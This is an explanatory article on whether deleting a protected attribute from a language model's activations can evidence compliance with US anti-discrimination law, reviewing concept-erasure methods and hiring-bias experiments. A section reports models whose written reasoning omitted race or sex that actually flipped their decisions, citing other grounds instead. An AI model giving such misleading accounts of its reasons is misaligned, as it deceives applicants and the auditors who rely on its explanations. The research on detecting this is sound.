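# Can evidence from inside an AI model show compliance with anti-discrimination law?

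## What the law asks and what the internal evidence would be

US anti-discrimination law forbids employers, lenders and landlords from basing certain decisions on characteristics such as race or sex. The law also applies when a computer program makes the decision. Many employers now use a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, to read and score applications. Researchers have found ways to look inside such a model, find the signal that tracks an applicant's sex or race, and delete it. An employer could offer that deletion as evidence that its decisions are lawful.

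Suppose a logistics company hires warehouse staff with a language model that reads each résumé and marks it "interview" or "reject". A woman who was rejected sues, alleging that the model treats women less favorably. The company responds with a technical report describing how its engineers found the pattern of numbers that represents an applicant's sex in the model, deleted it, and checked that it was gone. The company argues that a model with no representation of sex cannot discriminate by sex.

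### Two legal claims

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that the law forbids employers, lenders and landlords from basing certain decisions on. A proxy is a permitted piece of information that stands in for a protected attribute because the two are correlated. A postcode can stand in for race where neighbourhoods are segregated, and a long gap in employment can stand in for sex. Proxies are difficult to deal with because the same information may also include something the employer has good reason to know.

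Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute, and lawyers usually call it intentional discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, forbids an employer to refuse to hire someone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". Employers rarely state such a reason, so plaintiffs mostly rely on circumstantial evidence. They often argue about whether the company would have decided differently if the applicant's sex had been different and everything else the same. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a chapter in a book on fairness and machine learning, describes this comparison and warns that it is a brittle test because it is hard to say what changing "only" a person's sex would mean.

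Disparate impact occurs when an unjustified practice that is neutral on its face falls more heavily on a protected group, whatever the employer intended. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes a trucking company that rejected women as drivers because of a test, although many of them had already done the work and the company had no evidence that the test measured anything the job required. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, obtained a settlement for the women in 2021, while Burrows was its chair. A disparity alone is not unlawful. The employer can defend the practice as job-related, and the plaintiff can reply that there is a less discriminatory alternative, a practice that serves the same business need with a smaller disparity.

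All three of the main federal statutes on jobs, housing and credit carry the disparate-treatment claim. They differ on disparate impact.

| Statute | Decisions it governs | Protected attributes | Disparate-impact claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII (1964) | Employment | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, pregnancy | Yes: Supreme Court ruling of 1971, and in the statute's own text since 1991 |
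| Fair Housing Act (1968) | Sale, rental, advertising and financing of housing | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability, family status | Yes: Supreme Court ruling of 2015 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) | Any aspect of a credit transaction | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, marital status, age, income from public assistance, use of consumer-credit rights | Disputed: no Supreme Court ruling |

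In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from Regulation B, the federal regulation that implements the credit statute. The regulation, which the CFPB now writes, had recognised disparate impact since 1977 under the name "effects test". In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB reasons that the Supreme Court looks for language about effects before it reads an impact claim into a statute, and that the credit statute has none. But the original regulation relied on congressional reports from the 1970s, which told courts they were free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices. The change took effect on July 21, 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), thought it unclear whether courts would agree with the CFPB. Courts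 may soon have to decide, because two civil-society groups sued over the change in October, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the organisations representing them.

Federal agencies have also pulled back in areas where the law clearly allows disparate impact claims. In January 2026, the housing department proposed to rescind its disparate impact regulations. Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that this would leave courts to work out the test on their own. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. None of this repeals a statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue. Fourteen state attorneys general also announced in September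 that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, as Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

The retreat to pursuing only intentional discrimination makes the logistics company's technical report more valuable. An agency with that focus mainly wants to know whether the model uses an applicant's sex, and deleting the model's signal for sex seems to show that it doesn't. But the rejected applicant can still ask how many women the model turned away and why.

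### Why a company would look inside the model

The older, simpler defence was that the company never gave the program the applicant's sex. In an introduction to disparate treatment for machine-learning researchers, Stanford AI Lab describes this as the first rebuttal from defenders of such models, but considers it insufficient because a model can easily predict the missing attribute from the other inputs.

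Language models make the difficulty worse because they read free text. Even if the employer blacks out names and pronouns, a résumé may still list a women's rugby club or a single-sex college. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, built a hiring test around cues of this kind. They added one line to anonymised résumés, stating membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly white one (Georgetown or Emory). They concede that a college also signals prestige and region. This is a problem for the employer too, because it cannot black out every such line without losing facts it may legitimately want.

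Another option is to tell the model, in its written instructions, to ignore sex. The model still has the information, so this works only if it follows the instruction. Karvonen and Marks contrast this with removing the model's ability to represent the attribute at all. They argue for the internal edit partly because a company cannot check an instruction against every combination of job advertisement, location and résumé. A model's internal representation of a concept tends to stay much the same from one text to the next, so a single edit might work for all of them.

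Internal evidence is also attractive in court because an expert witness can copy out a model's internal numbers and examine them as the model processes the disputed résumé. The expert has no comparable way to inspect, measure and alter a human recruiter's motives.

### What the engineers would find and delete

A language model is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetical operations. It converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from the surrounding words and computes new lists, and the last layer produces the answer, here "interview" or "reject". The numbers computed along the way are called activations. Training determines how the network uses them, and no programmer assigns them a meaning, so researchers have to work out afterwards what they represent.

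Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and three fix a point in a room. In the same way, a list of several thousand activations fixes a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, where distances and lines still work as usual. If engineers feed the model many résumés with women's names, and then the same résumés with men's names, the two sets of points will usually sit somewhat apart. The line from the centre of the men's set to the centre of the women's set gives a direction for sex. Moving along it shifts the activations from those typical of a man's résumé towards those typical of a woman's.

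Ablation is an edit that deletes or neutralises such a direction. Engineers can subtract the part of each point that lies along the direction, or they can move every point to the same neutral position along it, such as halfway between the two centres. Both versions leave the rest of the point unchanged. Karvonen and Marks's method applies the edit each time the model reads a text and does not change the stored model, so a company that relied on this method would have to show that the edit was running on the day it rejected the plaintiff.

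To check the result, engineers use a probe, a small classifier trained to read an attribute from activations. They train it on activations from résumés whose authors' sex they know, then test it on other résumés. If the test set has equal numbers of men and women, 50% accuracy is no better than chance. The company would naturally report that a probe beat chance before the edit but not after it. This wouldn't prove that the model contains no information about sex, because much of the research on erasing concepts has aimed to defeat linear classifiers, which separate two groups with a single flat boundary, and another kind of probe might still succeed.

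### Stopping the use of an attribute and removing information about it

A claim that a protected attribute has been "removed" from a model can mean two things. Removal of use means that the model's decision no longer changes when only that attribute changes. Removal of information means that no method can predict the attribute from the model's activations.

Suppose the warehouse model now recommends every applicant who holds a forklift licence and nobody else. Of the applicants, 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women have the licence. Changing an applicant's sex but not their licence status doesn't change the decision, so removal of use is complete. But the model has to represent the licence, so it still contains some information about sex. Guessing "man" for every licence-holder and "woman" for everybody else would be right for 120 of the 200 applicants, compared with about 100 by random guessing.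 The groups' selection rates (the share of each group's applicants who receive the favourable decision) also still differ, at 60% for men and 40% for women.

To remove the information about sex, the engineers would have to distort what the activations record about the licence until it no longer differed between men and women, and the company would lose some of what it wanted to know about applicants' licences. Men and women would then receive interviews at the same rate, because a decision computed only from activations that do not predict sex cannot predict sex either.

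The two kinds of removal therefore bear on different legal claims. Disparate treatment concerns whether sex affected the decision, which is close to the question of whether the model used it. Disparate impact starts from selection rates, which depend on the information that remains. This correspondence is only approximate, because disparate-impact law does not require equal rates. If the job consists of driving forklifts, the company's 20-point gap may well be lawful, but if new staff can learn to drive one in two days on site, the licence requirement looks more like the truckers' test.

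### The four statements inside the company's claim

The company's defence sounds like a single assertion, but it contains four:

1. The engineers found the model's signal for sex.
2. They removed it.
3. The company's decisions no longer depend on sex.
4. The company has therefore met its legal duty.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. The engineers may have found a real signal but failed to remove it, because a network can hold the same attribute in several places or forms, which researchers call redundant encoding. The résumé also still contains the women's rugby club after the edit, and the network may recompute the applicant's sex from it in a later layer.

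Even if the deletion succeeded, the decisions can still depend on sex if the model learned to mark down the rugby club directly, without using a general concept of "woman". Stanford AI Lab's companion piece on disparate impact counts reliance on a strong proxy as disparate treatment, so the company could lose on the claim its report was meant to answer. The company's decisions also depend on sex if a recruiter reads the recommended résumés with the names restored and picks the men, whether or not the model's recommendations do.

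Decisions can also break the law without depending on sex, as with the forklift rule if the job does not need the licence. The report also covers only one attribute. Deleting a signal for sex proves nothing about race, religion or national origin, which Title VII also protects. The duty to accommodate a worker's disability or religious practice does not depend on comparing groups.

Evidence that a model represents sex also does not show that its use is unlawful. Any probe may be able to detect sex in the model's activations even if that information never affects a score. The statutes regulate decisions about people, not the contents of a program's activations, so an employer can comply without having edited the model. A plaintiff whose expert finds that the model still represents sex has not yet shown that the model used that information.

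## How a protected attribute is found and removed inside a model

The logistics company's technical report would have to name the method its engineers used to delete the signal, because methods differ in what they guarantee. Affine concept editing, which Karvonen and Marks used for their internal edit, fits the company's case most closely. Other methods are designed to prevent whole classes of probes from recovering the signal. Distributed alignment search instead locates the signal by its effect on the model's decisions.

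### Affine concept editing

Engineers first need two sets of texts that differ in the attribute. Karvonen and Marks used short scenarios written by a language model rather than real résumés. The scenarios involve hiring, credit and similar decisions, and they signal a person's race and sex. The researchers ran each model on both sets and, at every layer, averaged the activations over all tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model treats as units) to get a mean for each group.

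They then subtract one mean from the other and divide each number in the result by the corresponding activation's standard deviation, which measures how much it varies. This gives less weight to activations that vary widely. Finally, they rescale the list to length 1 to get the direction u.

To find how far along u a point v lies, multiply each number in v by the matching number in u and add up the results. Mathematicians write this sum as ⟨v, u⟩. The neutral position b is halfway between the positions of the two group means. The edit is

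v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

The term in brackets measures how far v lies from neutral, and the edit moves v back by that distance along u. This edit happens at every layer and every token.

Suppose a model has only two activations, with a mean of (3, 1) for men and (1, 1) for women. The difference is (2, 0), which scales to the unit vector u = (1, 0), and the neutral value b is 2. A man applies and produces the activations (2.8, 0.5), while a woman with the same qualifications produces (1.2, 0.5). His first activation is 0.8 above neutral and hers is 0.8 below, so the edit changes both applicants' activations to (2, 0.5). If the model scores applicants by adding half the first activation to the second, their scores change from 1.9 and 1.1 to 1.5 each. The edit doesn't require anyone to tell the model the applicants' sex, but it moves men and women in opposite directions, which raises a separate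 legal question.

A cruder edit sets the position along u to zero, so both applicants would become (0, 0.5) and score 0.5. Suppose the company interviews anyone who scores above 1.2. Before any edit, only the man would get an interview. Both applicants would get one after affine editing, but neither would after zeroing. Zero is also well outside the values that later layers of this model normally receive, so those layers may respond badly. In Karvonen and Marks's early trials, zeroing worked on two models but left Google's Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

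The scaling has a side effect that the example does not show. Suppose the means are (3, 2) and (1, 1), and the two activations have standard deviations of 4 and 1. Scaling changes the raw difference of (2, 1) to (0.5, 1), so u now points mostly along the second number. After the edit, the group means are (2.6, 1.2) and (1.4, 1.8). They are equal along u but still differ in other directions, and a probe that uses one of those directions can detect the difference. Karvonen and Marks kept the scaling because it reduced the damage to Gemma-3's general knowledge. They also correct for race and sex in the same step, and unless those two directions are perpendicular, each correction moves the point slightly off the other's midpoint. Neither problem defeats their purpose, which was to neutralise the attributes' influence on decisions, not necessarily to erase every trace of them, and the gaps in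 their hiring tests did shrink. But it would be wrong to say that the edited model has no information about sex.

### Defeating linear probes

Earlier researchers had a stricter aim, which was to prevent any linear classifier from recovering the attribute. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) worked towards this in *Null It Out* by training a linear classifier to predict the attribute, deleting the direction it relied on, and repeating the process with a new classifier on what remained. They needed more than one round because several directions can each carry part of the same attribute.

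Every round also deletes more of the space. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used the method to remove information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, an older language model that represents each token with 768 numbers. Twenty rounds removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still identify parts of speech better than chance. For a two-way attribute such as gender, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) had already described a shorter method in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. They deleted only the line that joins the two group means, which hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the older method and disturbed the rest of the space less.

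Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same mean activations. A linear classifier multiplies the activations by fixed weights and adds them up, so its average output for women depends only on women's average activations. If men's average activations are the same, so is the classifier's average output for them, and it can do no better than a constant guess. This also explains why the older method needed so many rounds. The direction a classifier relies on is usually not the line between the means, so deleting it leaves the means different, just as scaling did above.

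LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the edit that makes the means equal while moving the points as little as possible on average. It rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in every direction, deletes whatever correlates with the attribute, and then reverses the rescaling. In the example where affine editing left a gap, LEACE would bring both means to (2, 1.5) if the groups were the same size. Belrose and colleagues edit a whole model one layer at a time, from the first to the last, fitting each edit to the activations that the edited earlier layers produce. Fitting every edit to the unedited model may leave the attribute in place, because each edit changes what later layers receive.

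In the theorem, "better than a constant guess" means a lower penalty of the kind engineers use in training, which grows with the size of an error, and not a higher number of right answers. Suppose three women have an activation of 1 and one has −3, while three men have −1 and one has 3. Both means are 0, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way does no better than a constant guess by this measure. But a cut-off at zero sorts six of the eight people correctly. If the company interviewed everyone above zero, it would interview three of the four women and one of the four men. The guarantee makes the groups' average scores equal under any linear scoring rule, but it doesn't make their selection rates equal.

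An equal average across all applicants does not guarantee an equal average within each occupation. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations for a set of short biographies, then used a classifier to predict each person's profession. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier identified their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while overall accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158. The gap could also widen again if a company kept training its model after the edit.

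LEACE makes the smallest change overall, even if that change destroys information the company needs. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduced a variant called SPLINCE, which also removes the linear signal but leaves the activations' covariance with a chosen label (how strongly the two vary together) unchanged. In the warehouse, the label could be the forklift licence. Suppose that in the first example both activations tend to be higher, by the same amount, for licence-holders. Affine editing sets the first activation to 2 for everybody, which deletes its share of the licence signal. SPLINCE would rebuild the first activation from the second, so that both still rise with the licence, and both applicants' activations would become (1.5, 0.5).

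This matters when the rest of the model stays unchanged. If the company trained a new linear scoring rule on the edited activations, with no penalty on large weights, LEACE and SPLINCE would produce the same scores, because both collapse the same line and keep the same information. SPLINCE also faces the conflict over the licence. More men than women held one, so a linear formula that identified licence holders perfectly would have different averages for the two groups, which the equal-means rule excludes.

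### Defeating nonlinear probes

A probe that can draw curved or broken boundaries can still detect the attribute when the group means are equal. Suppose the activation is 0 for every woman, −1 for half the men and 1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, but a probe can identify the women by checking whether the activation is close to 0. Belrose and colleagues conjectured that nobody can feasibly block every nonlinear probe without severely damaging the activations, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a network could store the attribute in something like encrypted form.

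Two newer methods have brought the probes their developers tried close to chance. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) train a series of networks that rewrite the activations step by step. Each network lowers a measure of the activations' statistical dependence on the attribute while preserving as much as it can of their dependence on the task. In theory the measure reaches zero only when the activations and the attribute are independent, but engineers have to estimate it from a limited sample. In tests on BERT that targeted gender in biographies and race in social-media posts, Obliviator brought the strongest nonlinear probes down to about chance, while the best rival methods left them 8 to 14 points above it.

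Removing the attribute made the model less accurate at its task, especially when the method had no task labels. When Akbari and colleagues switched to a more capable DeepSeek model and supplied the profession labels, the loss of accuracy on biographies was mild. The loss grew when they skewed the data so that posts in one dialect were mostly happy and posts in the other mostly sad. They concluded that its size depends heavily on how well the data represent the real population. An employer whose past applicants had very uneven qualifications by sex could have the same problem.

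Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, try to do less damage by keeping each edit close to activations that real texts produce. They train a nonlinear probe and calculate which small change to each activation would most weaken the probe's reading. They keep only the part of that change that lies along directions in which nearby real activations already vary. They repeat this step many times, training a fresh probe every eight rounds. Their strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE, then a correction for differences in how the two groups spread around their means.

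The tests of LEACE and MANCE++ covered 13 language models and three concepts, one of them gender. After each edit, a newly trained nonlinear probe measured how much information about the concept remained. A cap limited how much the edit could reduce accuracy on a second property, which was profession when gender was the target. With a cap of one percentage point, the probe's accuracy averaged about 18 points above chance after LEACE and 1.6 points above chance after MANCE++. With a cap of three points, the MANCE++ average fell to zero. These averages exclude cases where the edit exceeded the cap, which happened with MANCE++ in 6 of 39 cases under the one-point cap and 2 of 39 under the three-point cap.

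Gender was difficult to remove because it correlates strongly with profession. MANCE++ reached chance on 3 of the 13 models under the one-point cap and on 12 under a five-point cap. Obliviator did not reach chance on any model under either cap. The cap probably explains much of the apparent conflict with Akbari and colleagues, who let their method run until the probe failed and accepted the loss in profession accuracy. The two groups also used mostly different models.

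Obliviator also has a practical drawback for the warehouse. It may change the length of the list of activations, and the model's next layer cannot accept a list of a different length. Obliviator would still suit a company that trains a separate classifier on the activations, but not one whose language model writes "interview" or "reject" itself. MANCE keeps the original length.

Avitan and colleagues describe MANCE's zeros as measurements with one kind of probe, not as proof of independence. The probe was a small network with 128 units in its middle layer, and a larger one might find more. They counted a model as "at chance" when the probe's accuracy was within half a percentage point of chance, but with 2,400 test texts, random error alone is about two points either way. They also chose each method's best round on those same test texts, which makes the results look slightly better than they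 are. They measured activations at only one middle layer of each model and did not check whether any model's decisions changed.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search looks for the part of a model's activations that changes its decision, rather than for what a probe can read. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) applies it to two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. The models made decisions about invented university and job applicants whose names suggested their race.

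The researchers start with two applicants, Connor and Lakesha, who have different qualifications. They put Connor's name on Lakesha's application and record the model's decision. Then they run Lakesha's application under her own name, but copy in part of the activations from the run on Connor's application. An optimiser adjusts which part to copy until, over many pairs, copying it changes decisions the same way changing the name does. The result is a subspace, a set of directions rather than a single one.

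On pairs that the search had not used, copying the subspace gave the same decision as changing the name up to 85% of the time in Gemma and 72% in LLaMA. Nguyen and Tan had balanced the pairs, so guessing would match the decision about half the time. Gemma's subspace had 500 of 2,048 dimensions, far more than the single direction that affine editing changes. They neutralised the subspace by replacing each applicant's values in it with the average over all races. Deleting the subspace outright reduced bias in admissions but made Gemma reject every job applicant, much as zeroing had disabled Gemma-3.

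This is better evidence than any probe result about whether a model has stopped using race, because the search tests race by its effect on decisions. Still, the match was imperfect, and names may affect the model's decisions in other ways. The subspace also depended on how the applications were presented. When Nguyen and Tan changed the applicant's profile from sentences to a bulleted list, copying the old subspace worked no better than copying a random one.

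### What a developer could certify

| Method | What the developer could truthfully state |
|---|---|
| Zeroing a direction | The activations no longer vary along the direction we found for sex. |
| Affine concept editing | Every applicant now has the same neutral position along that direction. |
| Repeated nullspace projection | The linear classifiers we trained after the last round did no better than chance. |
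| LEACE | Men and women have the same average activations in our data, so a linear classifier trained on them in the usual way cannot learn sex. |
| SPLINCE | The same as for LEACE, and the activations' covariance with the forklift licence has not changed. |
| Obliviator or MANCE | The nonlinear probes we tried did about as well as chance, and the edit cost this many points of accuracy on the task. |
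| Distributed alignment search, then averaging | We found a subspace that changes decisions as a new name does in this share of test pairs, and all applicants now have the same values in it. |

Even with LEACE, the means are guaranteed to be exactly equal only for the texts the engineers used to fit the edit. The résumés of the warehouse's next thousand applicants will have slightly different means. If the engineers fitted the edit to invented scenarios, as Karvonen and Marks did, the difference could be large, and the company would have to measure it on real résumés from people whose sex it knows.

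## What removal achieved in hiring and admissions experiments

The edits matter to a rejected applicant only if they change the model's decisions. Two studies edited models and then counted their decisions. Karvonen and Marks almost closed the gaps they had found, while Nguyen and Tan had mixed results, including some outright failures.

### Gaps that appeared with realistic detail

Karvonen and Marks used a paired test, which compares decisions on two applications that differ only in signals of a protected attribute. They took 111 real résumés from IT workers and gave each one names and pronouns suggesting a Black or White man or woman. A model acting as a screening agent then recommended whether to interview each applicant. Because the qualifications were identical, any gap in interview rates had to come from the names and pronouns or from chance.

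Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest said that discrimination is illegal, and the longest set out principles of fair hiring over several paragraphs. Another warned of legal trouble if the model favoured or penalised any group, and the last told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions. These instructions seemed to work in a bare prompt, where the race gap averaged 2 percentage points or less in all four open-weight models (those whose stored numbers are public, so anyone can run and edit them).

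The gaps grew when Karvonen and Marks added job locations and a description of company culture from Meta's careers page. Mistral Small 24B then selected 45.5% of applicants with Black names and 33.9% of those with White names for interviews, a gap of nearly 12 percentage points. The gap reached 15 points under one of the four instructions. Three closed models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had average race gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps between men and women were generally smaller.

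When these gaps appeared, they favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page caused them, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted it. An employer could not dismiss gaps in this direction, because Title VII protects White and male applicants too.

### What the edit changed

Karvonen and Marks then applied affine concept editing to the four open-weight models, but not to the closed ones, because the method needs access to a model's activations. The table gives the race gap in interview rates before and after the edit, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Negative numbers mean the White group did better. In the college test, the only racial signal was the line about a historically Black or a predominantly White college. The General Motors prompt used that company's culture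 page and told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, shows how much the edit damaged the model's other abilities.

| Model | Meta, names | Meta, colleges | General Motors, names | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −1.0 | 5.7 → 0.2 | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −2.1 | 5.3 → −0.6 | 73.2% → 69.5% |
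| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.6 → 1.0 | 2.5 → 0.0 | 77.3% → 76.2% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 | 5.3 → 0.5 | 75.7% → 75.2% |

The college result is the most impressive because the engineers had fitted the edit to invented scenarios that signalled race in other ways. If editing the same direction also neutralises the effect of listing Howard or Morehouse on a résumé, the model probably represents race in a similar way whatever the clue. The edit reduced general ability only slightly in three of the models, but Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points on MMLU.

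On average across the four instructions, the remaining gaps were as small as Karvonen and Marks describe, typically under 1 point and always under 2.5, but some gaps under individual instructions were larger. When Gemma-3 12B received the instruction about hidden assumptions, its gap in favour of women grew from 3.6 points before the edit to 5.4 after it. Under the instruction that warned of legal trouble, the same model favoured the historically Black colleges by 8.6 points before the edit and the predominantly White ones by 4.5 after it. Some of this is probably chance, since each rate is based on about 220 decisions and a single decision moves it by almost half a point. But a company uses one prompt, so it would have to test that prompt rather than rely on the average.

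The edit also changed how many people got interviews. With Meta's text, Mistral's overall interview rate fell from 39.7% to 32.9%, and Gemma-3 12B's rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias. That explanation fits Mistral, where the rate for Black names fell to roughly the rate for White names, which hardly moved. It fits Gemma-3 12B less well, because both groups ended at about 67%, well above the 58.6% that applicants with Black names had before. The edit probably altered something besides the treatment of race and sex.

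The experiment covered only two races, two sexes and one occupation, so it provides no direct evidence about, for example, warehouse staff or applicants who are Asian, over 40 or disabled. Its prompts also typically had no detailed job description.

### Written reasoning that leaves out race and sex

Reading a model's explanations would be much easier than editing its activations. Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and a company could search that text for any mention of race or sex. Karvonen and Marks tried this on closed models. Asking for reasoning mostly removed the race gap that Meta's text had caused, but the gap came back when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10% of candidates. In the settings with significant gaps, neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any explanation that mentioned race or sex.

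Claude 4 Sonnet's developer had trained it to reason before answering. In one setting, it recommended interviews for Black and female applicants at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher than for White and male applicants. For 63 résumés, the decision flipped when the demographic signal changed, and again none of the reasoning acknowledged this. One of these résumés described a long career in military IT. The model judged the skills transferable and recommended an interview when the applicant was named Tamika Williams, but it cited the same military background as a reason for doubt and rejected the applicant when he was named Todd Baker.

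Later work suggests that models often, but not always, leave such influences out of their stated reasoning. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the reasoning correlated only moderately with bias in the answers, mostly below 0.6. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reused Karvonen and Marks's résumés on seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. It called an influence "unverbalized" if the model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the decisions that flipped. Several influences of race and sex met that definition, and they again favoured women and Black applicants, by about 3 to 5 points.

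In many other cases the models cited race or sex too often to meet the definition, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in most of the tests of sex. Some of these tests stated the person's sex outright, using "male Director" instead of a man's name, for example, which may have prompted the models to mention it. Under the definition, saying that sex is "not a factor" also counts as citing it. Even so, a company cannot rely on explanations that leave out race and sex as evidence that they played no part.

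### An edit that sometimes broke the model

Nguyen and Tan invented university applicants with a grade average and a number of activities and recommendation letters, and job applicants with years of experience, a degree and referrals. They gave each profile Asian, Black, Latino and White names and recorded four decisions, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0. Their bias score is the standard deviation of those four numbers, averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. It is 0 if race never changes a decision and 50 if every profile gets two acceptances and two rejections.

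Unlike the models in Karvonen and Marks's tests, Gemma 2B favoured White applicants. It admitted 62% of them to university and about 50% of equally qualified Black applicants. Instructions not to discriminate did not help. One raised Gemma's bias score in hiring from 8.55 to 20.34, and several others made it reject every applicant.

The researchers then edited the race subspace, either by averaging applicants' values in it or by deleting it (projection).

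| Model and task | Bias score before | After averaging | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, admissions | 13.54 | 5.75 | 2.60 |
| Gemma 2B, hiring | 8.55 | 5.31 | 0 (rejected everyone) |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B, admissions | 14.20 | 9.58 | 9.48 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B, hiring | 26.79 | 37.84 | 0 (rejected everyone) |

Projection cut Gemma's bias in admissions by 80.8%, the best result in the study. In hiring, the same edit made Gemma reject every applicant, which earned a perfect bias score because all races were treated alike. Gemma also rejected everyone when Nguyen and Tan deleted the same number of random directions, so the collapse in hiring may have had nothing to do with race. Averaging was safer and reduced Gemma's hiring bias by 37.89%.

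LLaMA's results were worse than its admissions score suggests. Before averaging, it admitted Asian applicants 5.5 percentage points more often than White applicants, but afterwards it favoured White applicants by 6 points. In hiring, its acceptance rate fell from 83% to about 20% for Asian applicants and rose from 50% to about 85% for White applicants.

A subspace found in one setting did not reliably work in another. The subspace from admissions worked well on Gemma's hiring decisions, cutting the bias score from 7.28 to 2.67. But copying the same subspace failed on university profiles formatted as a bulleted list, and averaging over it there reduced Gemma's overall acceptance rate from about 41% to under 4%. A company that redesigned its application form could face the same problem.

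### Why the two experiments disagree

Several differences between the experiments could explain their different results, but the cause is uncertain because neither team tried the other's edit on its own models. Nguyen and Tan's subspaces were much larger than the single direction per attribute that Karvonen and Marks edited, and probably also carried information about qualifications. Nguyen and Tan edited only one layer, at the last token before the answer, where the model has already combined much of what it read. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer and every token, so later layers had less chance to pick up race from text that the edit had missed.

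The way each team found its directions could explain the difference in transfer. Karvonen and Marks averaged over many kinds of scenario, which tends to cancel out anything specific to one kind. Nguyen and Tan's optimiser searched for directions that changed decisions in one fixed template, so it may have found something specific to that template. Nguyen and Tan's models were also far smaller, with 2 and 3 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), compared with 12 to 27 billion for Karvonen and Marks. Nguyen and Tan found that a small change in the prompt's wording could make their models accept or reject everyone.

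The two teams also measured different things. Karvonen and Marks report the net gap between groups, while Nguyen and Tan's score counts every case that race decided. If changing the name gains ten Black applicants an interview and loses ten others theirs, the net gap is zero, but Nguyen and Tan's score counts all 20 cases.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave models 24,024 pairs of profiles with Black and White names. GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, gave the two profiles different decisions in 1,396 pairs, favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. The net gap was only 2.1 percentage points, but the name changed the outcome in 5.8% of pairs. To show removal of use, the logistics company should therefore report how many pairs received different decisions as well as the net gap.

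### Where the gaps come from

A language model first learns to predict ordinary text, and alignment training then teaches it to follow instructions and conform to human norms. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested whether alignment training affects a model's hiring choices. They had 29 models choose between two candidates for jobs in 177 occupations, with 70,800 choices per model. Each résumé explicitly stated the candidate's sex, race and disability status. The two candidates also differed in qualifications, so the researchers used regression to separate the effects of these traits from the effects of qualifications.

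Models with alignment training chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. They chose disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability. In ten comparisons of a model before and after alignment training, the advantage for women grew by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disability by 152%.

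These percentages are large because the starting effects were very small. Women's advantage in the odds of selection rose from about 3% to about 13%. Alignment training also increased the weights the models gave to qualifications by 235% to 352%. Compared with qualifications, therefore, race and sex gained a little weight and disability lost some.

Other models don't show the same pattern. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports similar regressions for six open models (Ernie 4.5, Falcon H1, Gemma 3, GLM 4, Granite 4 and Ministral 3) before and after this later training. The effect of race did not grow in any of them, and in Gemma 3 a disadvantage for Black applicants disappeared. The effect of sex grew in two. The penalty for being over 40 grew in five, most in Granite 4 and GLM 4. Alignment training can evidently change how a model treats protected groups, but the direction of the change depends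 on the model and the attribute.

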